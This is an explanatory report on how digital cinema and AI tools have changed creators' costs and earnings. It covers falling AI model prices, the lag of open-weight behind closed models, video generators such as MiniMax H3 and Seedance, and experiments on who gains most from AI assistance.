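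Large chains also had better access to finance. The three biggest in North America jointly negotiated funding on Wall Street. Distributors offered cinemas a subsidy for each digital film they booked, but many art-house cinemas showed too few films from the major studios to benefit much. A cinema owner in Wisconsin could not get a satisfactory deal for his drive-in because it closed for part of the year.

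Michelle Haugerud ran a single-screen cinema in Harmony, Minnesota, a town of 1,020 people. She paid for the conversion with donations and help from a bank, but ticket sales did not rise. Distributors wanted her to show each new film for three weeks, which was too long for a small town, so she missed films she knew would sell. By contrast, the Wisconsin owner's three-screen cinema attracted more people after the conversion, and his drive-in had an excellent summer.

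*20% of U.S. movie houses, many in rural areas, may close* (January 2013) reported a forecast that one in five American cinemas would have to shut because they could not afford to convert to digital projection. The effect of the conversion on closures is hard to isolate. The Census Bureau counted 4,879 indoor cinemas in 2007 and 4,561 in 2012, a fall of about 1.3% a year. Figures from the marketing research company WARC imply almost the same rate from 1995 to 2017, so cinemas were closing anyway. The Census figures stop before studios had finished withdrawing film prints.

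Some cinemas closed because of the conversion to digital projection. Cinema Treasures (2014) reports that many older cinemas could not convert, although it also lists one in New York State that converted and still closed. Others avoided closure by asking their communities for money. Renew Theaters in Pennsylvania, for example, raised $367,000 to convert three screens.

Half of France's cinemas had only one screen. The national and regional governments subsidised cinemas with up to three screens unless they belonged to a large chain. Caoui writes that inability to convert to digital projection was not a significant cause of closures. Cinemas that waited to convert paid less, since the average list price of a digital projector fell from €88,000 in 2005 to €40,000 in 2012. But they could wait only as long as distributors still supplied film prints.

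### Long tail or superstars?

People disagree about whether cheap production and digital distribution spread audiences more evenly. The long-tail account, which Chris Anderson popularised in a 2006 book, emphasises the many works that each sell a little. A bookshop might stock 50,000 titles, while Amazon could offer a million. Waldfogel cites an estimate that Americans gained $1 billion a year from this wider choice of books.

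The superstar account comes from a 1981 paper by the economist Sherwin Rosen. If a singer can reach millions of listeners with one recording, most listeners can choose the singer they like best, so a small difference in talent can produce a huge difference in income. People also tend to choose what others have chosen. Cheaper copying and distribution may therefore increase the stars' advantage.

Waldfogel's 2022 study found that audiences were highly concentrated, which supports the superstar account on that point. He calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every work has an audience of the same size and close to 1 if one work has nearly the whole audience. It was 0.94 for both films and television series and 0.81 for books. The figure for books covers only bestsellers and would almost certainly be higher if it included other books. These figures mostly describe a single year, so they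 cannot show whether audiences had become more or less concentrated.

In *Digitization and Flexibility*, Yang, Anderson and Gordon (2021) studied South Korean cinemas from 2006 to 2016 and found that digital projection was associated with both a wider variety of films and more showings of the most popular ones. Showings became more concentrated on hits only on weekend evenings, when demand was highest, and became less concentrated at other times. An independent film therefore had a better chance of being shown on a Tuesday afternoon, but not on a Saturday night. These benefits took at least four years to appear, and variety in larger cinemas fell at first.

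Both accounts can be true, because independents can produce more of the hits while hits still attract most of the audience. Waldfogel's figures on independents show that more newcomers can become stars, but not whether the income gap between stars and everyone else has narrowed.

### What creators earned

Using American tax records, Waldfogel found that the number of self-employed creators in publishing, music, film and the other arts doubled from about half a million in 1997 to a million in 2016. Their total receipts, before expenses, rose from about $16 billion to $24 billion after adjusting for inflation, but the average fell from about $30,000 to $24,000.

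The average could have fallen without established artists earning any less. If the original half-million creators had kept earning $16 billion between them, the newcomers would have shared the other $8 billion, or $16,000 each, which would have pulled the average down. Waldfogel's survey data on actors, musicians, writers and photographers fit this explanation fairly well, since earnings in the middle and at the top stayed stable while those at the bottom fell. Many of the newcomers may have worked part-time, and some may have been glad to earn anything from their art.

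Cheaper tools most clearly narrowed the gap in production, though film-makers waited years for them and still had to pay for labour. Distribution also became more accessible, but independents came to depend on companies such as Amazon, Netflix and YouTube, which can change what they buy or how much they pay. There is little sign that incomes became more equal. More people earned some money from art, but typical earnings did not rise, and low earners fell further behind.

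## How quickly do the best AI models become cheap or free?

Independent filmmakers waited about eight years for an affordable digital cinema camera. An AI model that matches the recent best is often cheap or free to download within months, but by then better models exist. A given level of ability has become several times cheaper each year, but the best available models have not clearly become cheaper, and some cost much more to run than their predecessors.

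Most of the evidence concerns language models, because researchers have tested them and tracked their prices for longer than they have for video generators. Artists use language models for scripts, subtitles, grant applications and code. Video generator prices may not fall at the same rate.

### The price of a fixed ability

Developers charge for language models by the token, which is often a word or part of one. The research organisation Epoch AI used six benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, to measure how fast the price of reaching a given score fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other tests and scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900.

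Prices can't keep falling that fast. At a factor of 40 a year, a price would drop to about a millionth of its starting level in 45 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model actually fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or a factor of three a year. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the earlier figures are not ideal evidence. They do not account for reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers may also have tuned cheap models to do well on those particular tests.

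Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid the problem with tokens by pricing the whole test. They multiply the number of tokens a model uses on a benchmark by the price per token, and then fit this equation:

ln(cost of the test) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × *t*

Here *t* is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient *c* measures how the cost changes when the score stays the same. Their main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, since few buyers would choose it.

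| Test | Yearly fall in cost, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mathematics (AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The figures cover April 2024 to November 2025. For software, the data are too sparse to rule out a rise in cost. In the highest band of science scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year, but in the lowest band it fell only 1.7-fold. One likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small, cheap model to imitate the answers of a large one. Distillation helps most with abilities that only large models had before.

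Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is also that costs fall "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a hard mathematics test. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or roughly fivefold at a yearly rate.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better models and software cut prices by about a factor of three a year, after allowing for cheaper chips and competition. Technical gains are permanent, but a company that cut its prices to win customers can raise them again. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first increase in the list price of an open-weight model.

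If a price falls steadily, people with less money can afford the same thing later. The wait is:

wait in years = ln(*P* / *B*) / ln(*f*)

*P* is today's price, *B* is what the buyer can afford, and *f* is the factor by which the price falls each year. Someone who earns $80 a month can afford a fiftieth as much as someone who earns $4,000, so she waits ln(50) / ln(*f*) years longer. The extra wait is 1.7 years if prices fall tenfold a year and 2.4 years if they fall fivefold. At the 1.7-fold rate for the simplest abilities, the extra wait is more than seven years, although those abilities were cheap to begin with.

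### The price of the current best

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer record-holders are larger and do much more reasoning per question. If the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much computing, the bill rises tenfold. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this continues, the best models may be limited to a smaller group of users with large budgets.

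The rate is uncertain because each test had only five to seven record-holders. Many artists pay a flat monthly fee rather than a price per token, so they are more likely to notice a rising cost as a lower cap on requests or a more expensive plan for the best model.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar split in list prices. Prices of economy models halved every 1.1 years and those of mid-priced models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. The flagship result is partly due to the method, because Du counts a model as a flagship if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model that becomes much cheaper leaves the category. The prices also aren't adjusted for what the models can do, which is probably why economy prices fell so much more slowly (less than twofold a year) than the prices Gundlach and colleagues measured.

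The high price of a new AI ability may not last long. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that cost $0.55, 96% less. Du concludes that the premium on reasoning reflected OpenAI's market power more than its costs.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open-model lag is the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a closed frontier model. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it estimated the lag since January at four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

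For each day of 2026 up to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the data and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of those runs. This rule is generous, and the lag grows from four months to six if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. The rise in the lag from three months to four is smaller than that two-month difference, so it is weak evidence that open models are losing ground.

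The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese developer Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model. If a new open leader arrives every *T* months and is *L* months behind at its release, the average lag is *L* + *T*/2. Launch-day figures therefore make open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

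Raschka found a lag of three months on 3 December 2026, though some people expect the lag to disappear. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had drawn a straight line through the lags on one popular index and found that it reached zero on that same day. He doubted the result himself, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months.

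*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point instead, the 4.8 months become six. These figures measure the time taken to match only the first closed model of an era, and closed developers release others in the meantime. The paper also suggests that the lag moves in cycles, growing when a closed developer finds a new technique and shrinking as others work out how to copy it.

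The lag is longer for some abilities than for others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA pieces. This kind of visual reasoning is probably closer to what a set designer or animator needs than the skills tested in a mathematics exam. On computer security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag, and AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found one of four to seven months.

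| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Many tests combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 tests | Just under 5 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
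| Barry | October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Many tests combined | 3 months |

### Benchmarks and small models

Benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can see the questions in a public test and train a model on tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. Distilled models also fail more often when a task differs from their training tasks. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, partly because of the software around it, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests they chose.

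The problem is likely to be worse for models small enough to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was between 6.3 and 7.4 months on two sets of exam questions and one combined index, but 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Votes have their own biases, but the much longer lag there suggests that exam scores overstate how good small models are.

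A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run, because the memory has to hold the model's weights, a working record of the text so far, and some overhead. At about half a byte per parameter, the card in the study (Nvidia's RTX 5090) can hold a model with up to 40 billion parameters if the text is fairly short. But some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens before they finish, which increases the working record from 6.6 to about 15 gigabytes and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

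The strongest open-weight models are far larger. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, and its weights alone would fill 17 of these cards. In Mozilla's figures from September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of a widely used index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below it. An illustrator who downloads a model for her own computer is therefore much further behind the frontier than the three or four months reported in headlines. To get closer, she has to pay a company to run a large open-weight model for her. Several companies can usually offer the same model, which helps keep the price down.

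### What a constant lag means

A follower who stays the same number of months behind never catches up, but her tools keep improving. If the frontier gains *v* points a year and the lag is *L* years, then:

gap in ability = *v* × *L*

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, a half-year lag should produce a gap of 7 points, close to the 8 Epoch AI measured. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so the same lag would mean a gap of 3 points.

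In the table, the leader starts at 160 points, roughly the frontier's level in spring 2026, and the follower stays half a year behind. In the first case, the leader gains 14 points every year. In the second case, it gains 14 points in the first year, 20 in the next and 28 in the third.

| Year | Leader, steady pace | Follower | Gap | Leader, speeding up | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
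| 0 | 160 | 153 | 7 | 160 | 153 | 7 |
| 1 | 174 | 167 | 7 | 174 | 167 | 7 |
| 2 | 188 | 181 | 7 | 194 | 184 | 10 |
| 3 | 202 | 195 | 7 | 222 | 208 | 14 |

If the frontier advances at a steady pace, the follower passes the leader's original 160 within the first year but is still 7 points behind the leader in the third. If the frontier speeds up, the follower has better tools in the second and third years than at a steady pace, but the gap doubles.

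Whether the gap between closed and open models grows also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. The research group METR measures the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, could manage tasks of about 12 hours. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are 4.4 months behind, so closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). An open model would then manage about 7 hours. If the pace and the lag both held for another year, the figures would be about 54 and 31 hours. The ratio would be the same, but the difference would have grown from 5 hours to 23.

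Mozilla also finds that the task length is doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. The calculation is simplified, though, and Dborin's line also pointed to parity.

How much a constant lag hurts depends on the job. A theatre that needs a model to translate surtitles reliably only has to wait a few extra months for one. But an animator competing for clients against studios with the newest model is at a disadvantage in every pitch.

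### Video: Seedance and MiniMax H3

ByteDance's closed model Seedance 2.0 came out in early 2026 and still led Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking in August. The Chinese developer MiniMax announced H3 on 31 July and released its weights in early August. 中财网's *MiniMax H3开源性价比碾压 视频生成成本仅旗舰1/3* (2026) cites an analyst report that ranked H3 in the top three for text-to-video, image-to-video and video editing, in a field where the leading models had mostly been closed.

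ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on the same day that MiniMax announced H3. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) tested both models with the same scripts, reference pictures and reference footage, and neither clearly won. Given a script for a single shot of a fox running through a museum at night, H3 kept the building consistent and the picture cinematic but left out most of the camera moves, while Seedance 2.5 made the moves but muddled the layout of the room. Both failed to produce matching footage from several cameras for training robots. The test was small, and the Seedance clips had a lower resolution, but evaluators in blind votes in October also could not reliably separate the two models.

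The lag in video was about half a year if H3 counts as matching only Seedance 2.0, and a few days if it also matches Seedance 2.5. Seedance 2.5 can still generate 30 seconds at once, twice as long as H3, and accepts up to 50 reference items, advantages that votes on single clips may not reflect.

The two companies' prices moved in opposite directions. MiniMax priced H3 at 0.8 yuan per second (about $7 a minute) at its highest resolution. 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax发布全模态生成模型H3* (2026) puts this at less than a third of the price of mainstream models, and H3's price at a lower resolution at less than half. Another analyst report, cited in 中财网's *AI视频双模型升级 加速专业影视工业化落地* (2026), says that Seedance 2.5 cost 50% more than its predecessor. The October list prices show the same difference. As with language models, Seedance's developer charged more for its newest model while a rival offered similar quality for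 less.

By late November, Pika H3 Flex, an open-weight model that seems from its name to be a version of H3, cost less than half as much as H3 had in October. Open weights are supposed to let a second company adapt a model and sell it for less, without paying to train one from scratch, and Pika may have done this with H3. But closed models became cheap too. FLUX 3 Max, another of the October leaders, cost little more than half as much as H3. Competition may therefore have lowered prices as much as open weights did.

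### What could lengthen the lag

Computing capacity may not keep up with demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If so, companies that run models could raise prices or favour large customers, and a downloadable model would be little help to someone who cannot rent a chip to run it. But a given task needs less computing each year, so the shortage should mostly affect people who want the newest abilities, not those content with last year's.

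Developers may also keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. The published lags compare open models with public closed ones, so they miss any stronger model that a company has not released. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. With a delay that long, a public lag of three months would really be almost seven. They add that such delays are not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model.

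Safety is one reason to hold models back. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than a hospital can. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replies that the same systems can also stop attacks, and his company used an open-weight model to defend itself during a breach. Withholding models affects artists too, though they have little use for hacking, because a general model has all its abilities in one set of weights. A developer that withholds a model because it can hack also withholds its ability to write and design.

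Licences can limit what people do with a model they have downloaded. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2 for non-commercial use only, so a studio could experiment with it but would need separate permission to use it on a commercial film. Some newer models have looser licences than their predecessors. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2 as open for restricted use, but its successors K2.5 and K2.6 as open for unrestricted use.

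The supply of open-weight models depends heavily on China. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia's chips without importing them, through data centres abroad. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reports, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to chips abroad entirely.

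The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a developer releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind at release, the average lag is five months. If it releases one every twelve months, the average lag is eight months. This assumes that no other developer releases a comparable model in between and, optimistically, that the less frequent releases are no further behind at launch.

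Chinese developers have some ways around a shortage of chips. They have often trained models with much less computing. Du estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a hundredth of the computing used for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, though the two were not equally capable. Several Chinese chipmakers also had H3 running on their own hardware on the day MiniMax released the weights. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training the next one, so this hardware support helps people use H3 more than it helps MiniMax train a successor.

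American politicians could restrict demand as well. In a report published on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies a security risk. According to The Record, they recommended keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. An independent filmmaker could still use H3 under those restrictions, but a studio with government clients might have to avoid it. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

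Without Chinese models, the lag for language models would be about three months longer, judging by Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December. Ergo is the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index, and on 3 December it was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Video would have fewer alternatives if Pika's model does depend on MiniMax's. Copies that people have already downloaded would keep working, but at the current pace a copy that nobody improves falls another 14 points behind the frontier each year.

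## Do people with fewer resources gain as much once they have the same tool?

People with weaker skills usually gain more from AI when someone else sets the task, but those who were already doing well often gain more when users have to decide what to do with it. Most experiments sort people by skill, education or past results rather than by money, and none of those below measured what artists earned, so they are better evidence about creators who lack skill than about those who lack money.

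### The early experiments

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40%, and MIT News reports that independent evaluators rated their work 18% higher. Those who wrote worst without ChatGPT improved most. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), most people who had ChatGPT handed in its text unchanged or lightly edited. People who submit the same chatbot's text will tend to get similar marks.

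Workplace studies found the same pattern. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* describes a study in which less experienced customer-support staff resolved 30% more issues per hour with AI, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but slightly less well. In another study, the quality of consultants' work rose by about 43% among the weaker half and 17% among the stronger half.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers get ideas for short stories from a language model. The 600 evaluators, who judged the 293 stories in the published data, rated those with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable. Less creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained little or nothing. *Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment with 31 writers and got a similar result, but a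 sample that small adds little evidence.

The stories with AI ideas also resembled each other more. Hauser and Doshi point out in the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* that each writer has a reason to use AI, because it improves her ratings, but readers get less variety if all writers use it.

The best-known exception is a 2023 experiment in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave half of 640 small-business owners free, unlimited use of a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half a business training guide, which almost nobody used. They had adapted the adviser to local conditions, so it might suggest joining a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of looking for venture capital.

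The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue and profits. But the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

Stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise more. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. A cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

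The researchers attribute the difference to judgement. A lack of cash may also have contributed, since monthly profits before the experiment ranged from about $15 to $340, and an owner with $15 can't buy much new stock. But a lack of cash would not lead anyone to spend more on advertising. A lack of schooling doesn't explain much either, because the median participant had a college degree.

### Experiments since 2025

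*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether gains from AI differ by education. In late 2025, 1,174 Argentine adults read an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out the cause of a business problem, and replied with a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1.

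Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a degree scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less education. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant in the more educated group scored higher than about 71% of the less educated group. With AI, the gap fell to 0.139 standard deviations, which would put the same participant ahead of about 56%.

Everyone then answered further questions without AI. Less educated participants who had used AI earlier scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had apparently learned something about the problem. But they still scored 0.200 standard deviations below the better-educated AI users. Someone whose subscription lapses might therefore keep only a little of the benefit. The experiment also required a personal computer, which excluded people who have only a phone.

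The evidence on visual art supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student illustrators in China to draw two pictures for passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. For the second picture, 168 could use an image generator. Those who used it averaged 53 points out of 100 after 15 minutes, which took an hour without AI. They improved slowly after that, and among people who worked the full 150 minutes, AI made no significant difference.

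Access to AI shortened the illustrators' work by 24 minutes on average and barely changed the quality of their pictures. For 36% of them, the picture made with AI was worse. An illustrator who normally takes two hours could use the saved time to take on a quarter more commissions, but only if she can find the clients.

The weakest quarter of the illustrators improved most, though the differences between quarters were not statistically significant. Some of their improvement may have been luck, because the correlation between scores on the two pictures was only 0.43 in the control group, so an illustrator who did badly on the first would often do better on the second anyway. The control group can help correct for this, but it had only 51 members, about 13 per quarter. Among AI users, the correlation was 0.13. Chen and colleagues think drawing technique mattered less because the generator did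 much of the drawing.

AI can even slow experts down. In a laboratory experiment in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, AI helped both design students and other students come up with more creative ideas. It also helped the other students turn their ideas into finished designs, but the design students took 57% longer at this stage with AI than without it, and their designs were no more creative. Videos showed them revising repeatedly, apparently because the AI's output did not fit their usual way of working. In a field experiment, professional designers using a newer model also had better ideas but took longer to execute them.

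Expertise still helps. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists got better results than laypeople from the same image generator because they wrote better prompts. This is consistent with the other experiments, since a tool can reduce experts' advantage without eliminating it.

The newer experiments therefore support the early finding about fixed tasks but do not overturn the Kenyan one. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers that found gains mainly among experienced developers. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes a field experiment at a telemarketing company where AI found promising customers and passed them to human sales staff. The more skilled staff became more creative at persuading these customers, while the less skilled staff got the same stream of difficult customers but didn't know enough to handle them.

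### Why the results differ

| Study | What people had to do | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Hand in a piece of business writing | Weaker writers |
| Doshi and Hauser | Turn an idea into a short story | Less creative writers |
| Cruces and colleagues | Solve a problem from documents provided | Less educated people |
| *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* | Finish a graphic design | Students without design training |
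| Telemarketing company, in *Harnessing Abundance* | Persuade customers the AI had found | More skilled staff |
| Otis and colleagues | Choose which advice to follow and carry it out | Businesses already doing well |

In the first four experiments, the researchers set the goal and accepted whatever people handed in. A chatbot can do much of the work in a task like that, so it supplies what the weaker participants lack. The Kenyan owners had to find their own problem, choose a solution and get customers to pay for it. An illustrator faces the same difference between drawing a cover that a publisher has specified and deciding which clients to look for.

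Judgement matters more when mistakes are hard to see. A director can tell at once that a generated hand has six fingers, but she may not notice that a chatbot's plan for releasing her film suits a company with a hundred times her budget. People who most need help may also rely on AI most, which helps them when it is right but hurts them when it is wrong. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, the lowest-rated customer-service agents used AI at a rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.3% for the highest-rated.

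Knowing where to use AI is a resource too. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Kim, Kim and Koning studied 515 fast-growing startups and told some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. A freelancer who works alone has fewer ways to learn where AI is useful than a large studio, which can hire people who have seen it used elsewhere.

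Even when AI raises two people's output equally, the one with more customers gains more money. Suppose it lets a new novelist and an established one each publish two books a year instead of one. If the new novelist sells 50 copies of each book and the established one sells 5,000, both double their sales, but the gap between them grows from 4,950 copies a year to 9,900.

A platform can remove some of these requirements by running the tool itself. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments on an international shopping site, where AI answered buyers' questions, improved searches and wrote product descriptions. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase. Smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this. The sellers didn't have to write prompts or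 choose among suggestions, which may be why the results look more like those of the fixed tasks.

### Pictures, books and songs for sale

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large stock-image marketplace that began to accept labelled AI images in December 2022. The site still banned them for some subjects, such as those involving brand names, so the researchers could compare markets with and without AI. Where the site allowed AI images, the number of active sellers rose by 88% and total sales by 39%, but the number of sellers who did not use AI fell by 23%.

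Sales per active seller therefore fell by about 26% (1.39 divided by 1.88 is 0.74). The site sets the same price for every image and pays sellers a third of it, so their average income probably fell by a similar amount. Niche subjects changed most, and production in some of them moved almost entirely to AI. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that some of the sellers who seemed to leave may instead have started using AI.

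The variety of images available to buyers rose by 28% to 35% on two measures of how much images differ. The marketplace gained 78% more new images a month, whereas the short-story experiment compared a similar number of works with and without AI. A larger collection can be more varied even if each picture is more like its neighbours. Chen and colleagues also conclude that AI did not reduce the variety of their illustrators' work.

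The two main studies of books seem at first to disagree. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, 2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 genre novels sold on Amazon, nearly all self-published. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned only 11.3% of the revenue in the period around their release. These books' share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

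Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of books selling copies grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. That gap is partly a result of the sample, which contains only books published since January 2023. The number of books therefore started very low, and older books usually sell less. Earnings in the first 90 days after release are a fairer measure. They fell in six of eight genres between 2023 books and 2025 books. Among books with no AI text, they fell in seven of eight genres and rose 35% in fantasy and horror, the last genre AI reached. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from others, though readers' tastes may also have changed.

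In the January version of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI had displaced established authors. Those who had begun publishing before language models spread were releasing more books in 2025 than before. Reimers and Waldfogel counted books, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue per book, so both can be right if authors publish more but earn less from each title. Reimers and Waldfogel also found no significant effect on prices. In both markets, competition seems to have reduced sales per work rather than prices.

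AI has changed what music gets uploaded faster than anyone has shown it changing what people listen to. *Dream machine* (2026) cites an April figure from the streaming service Deezer that AI made 44% of newly uploaded tracks, about 75,000 a day. It also cites a report that AI made 56.9% of new independent songs in China. A track that nobody plays doesn't directly harm other musicians, though it may make their tracks harder to find.

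Plays affect artists' pay because many streaming services have paid from a shared pool. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) explains that most services initially used the pro-rata method, which divides the pool among artists in proportion to their share of all streams. Under the user-centric method, each subscriber's money goes only to the artists that subscriber played.

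The choice between pro-rata and user-centric payment affects how much a fraudster can take. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each contribute $7 to the pool and play 500 tracks a month. A fraudster adds another $7 account and programs it to play his own AI tracks 20,000 times that month. He would collect about $270 under the pro-rata method, mostly at other musicians' expense, but only $7 under the user-centric one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) cites a US criminal case about a streaming scam that used synthetic tracks.

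### Why cheap tools might favour small producers

A large studio already employs illustrators, editors and translators, so AI mainly saves it money. AI lets a small company that could never afford them make things it could not make before. The experiments support this part of the argument, since people without a skill tend to gain most from a tool that supplies it.

Small firms also seem to be taking advantage of AI. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2026) examined company registrations in China up to the end of 2024. After ChatGPT was released, areas with more AI expertise saw a sharp rise in new companies. Small firms accounted for the entire increase, while the number of new large firms fell. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that startups built around AI have fewer layers of staff but similar valuations. These are not arts companies, but the same could happen at film studios or game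 developers.

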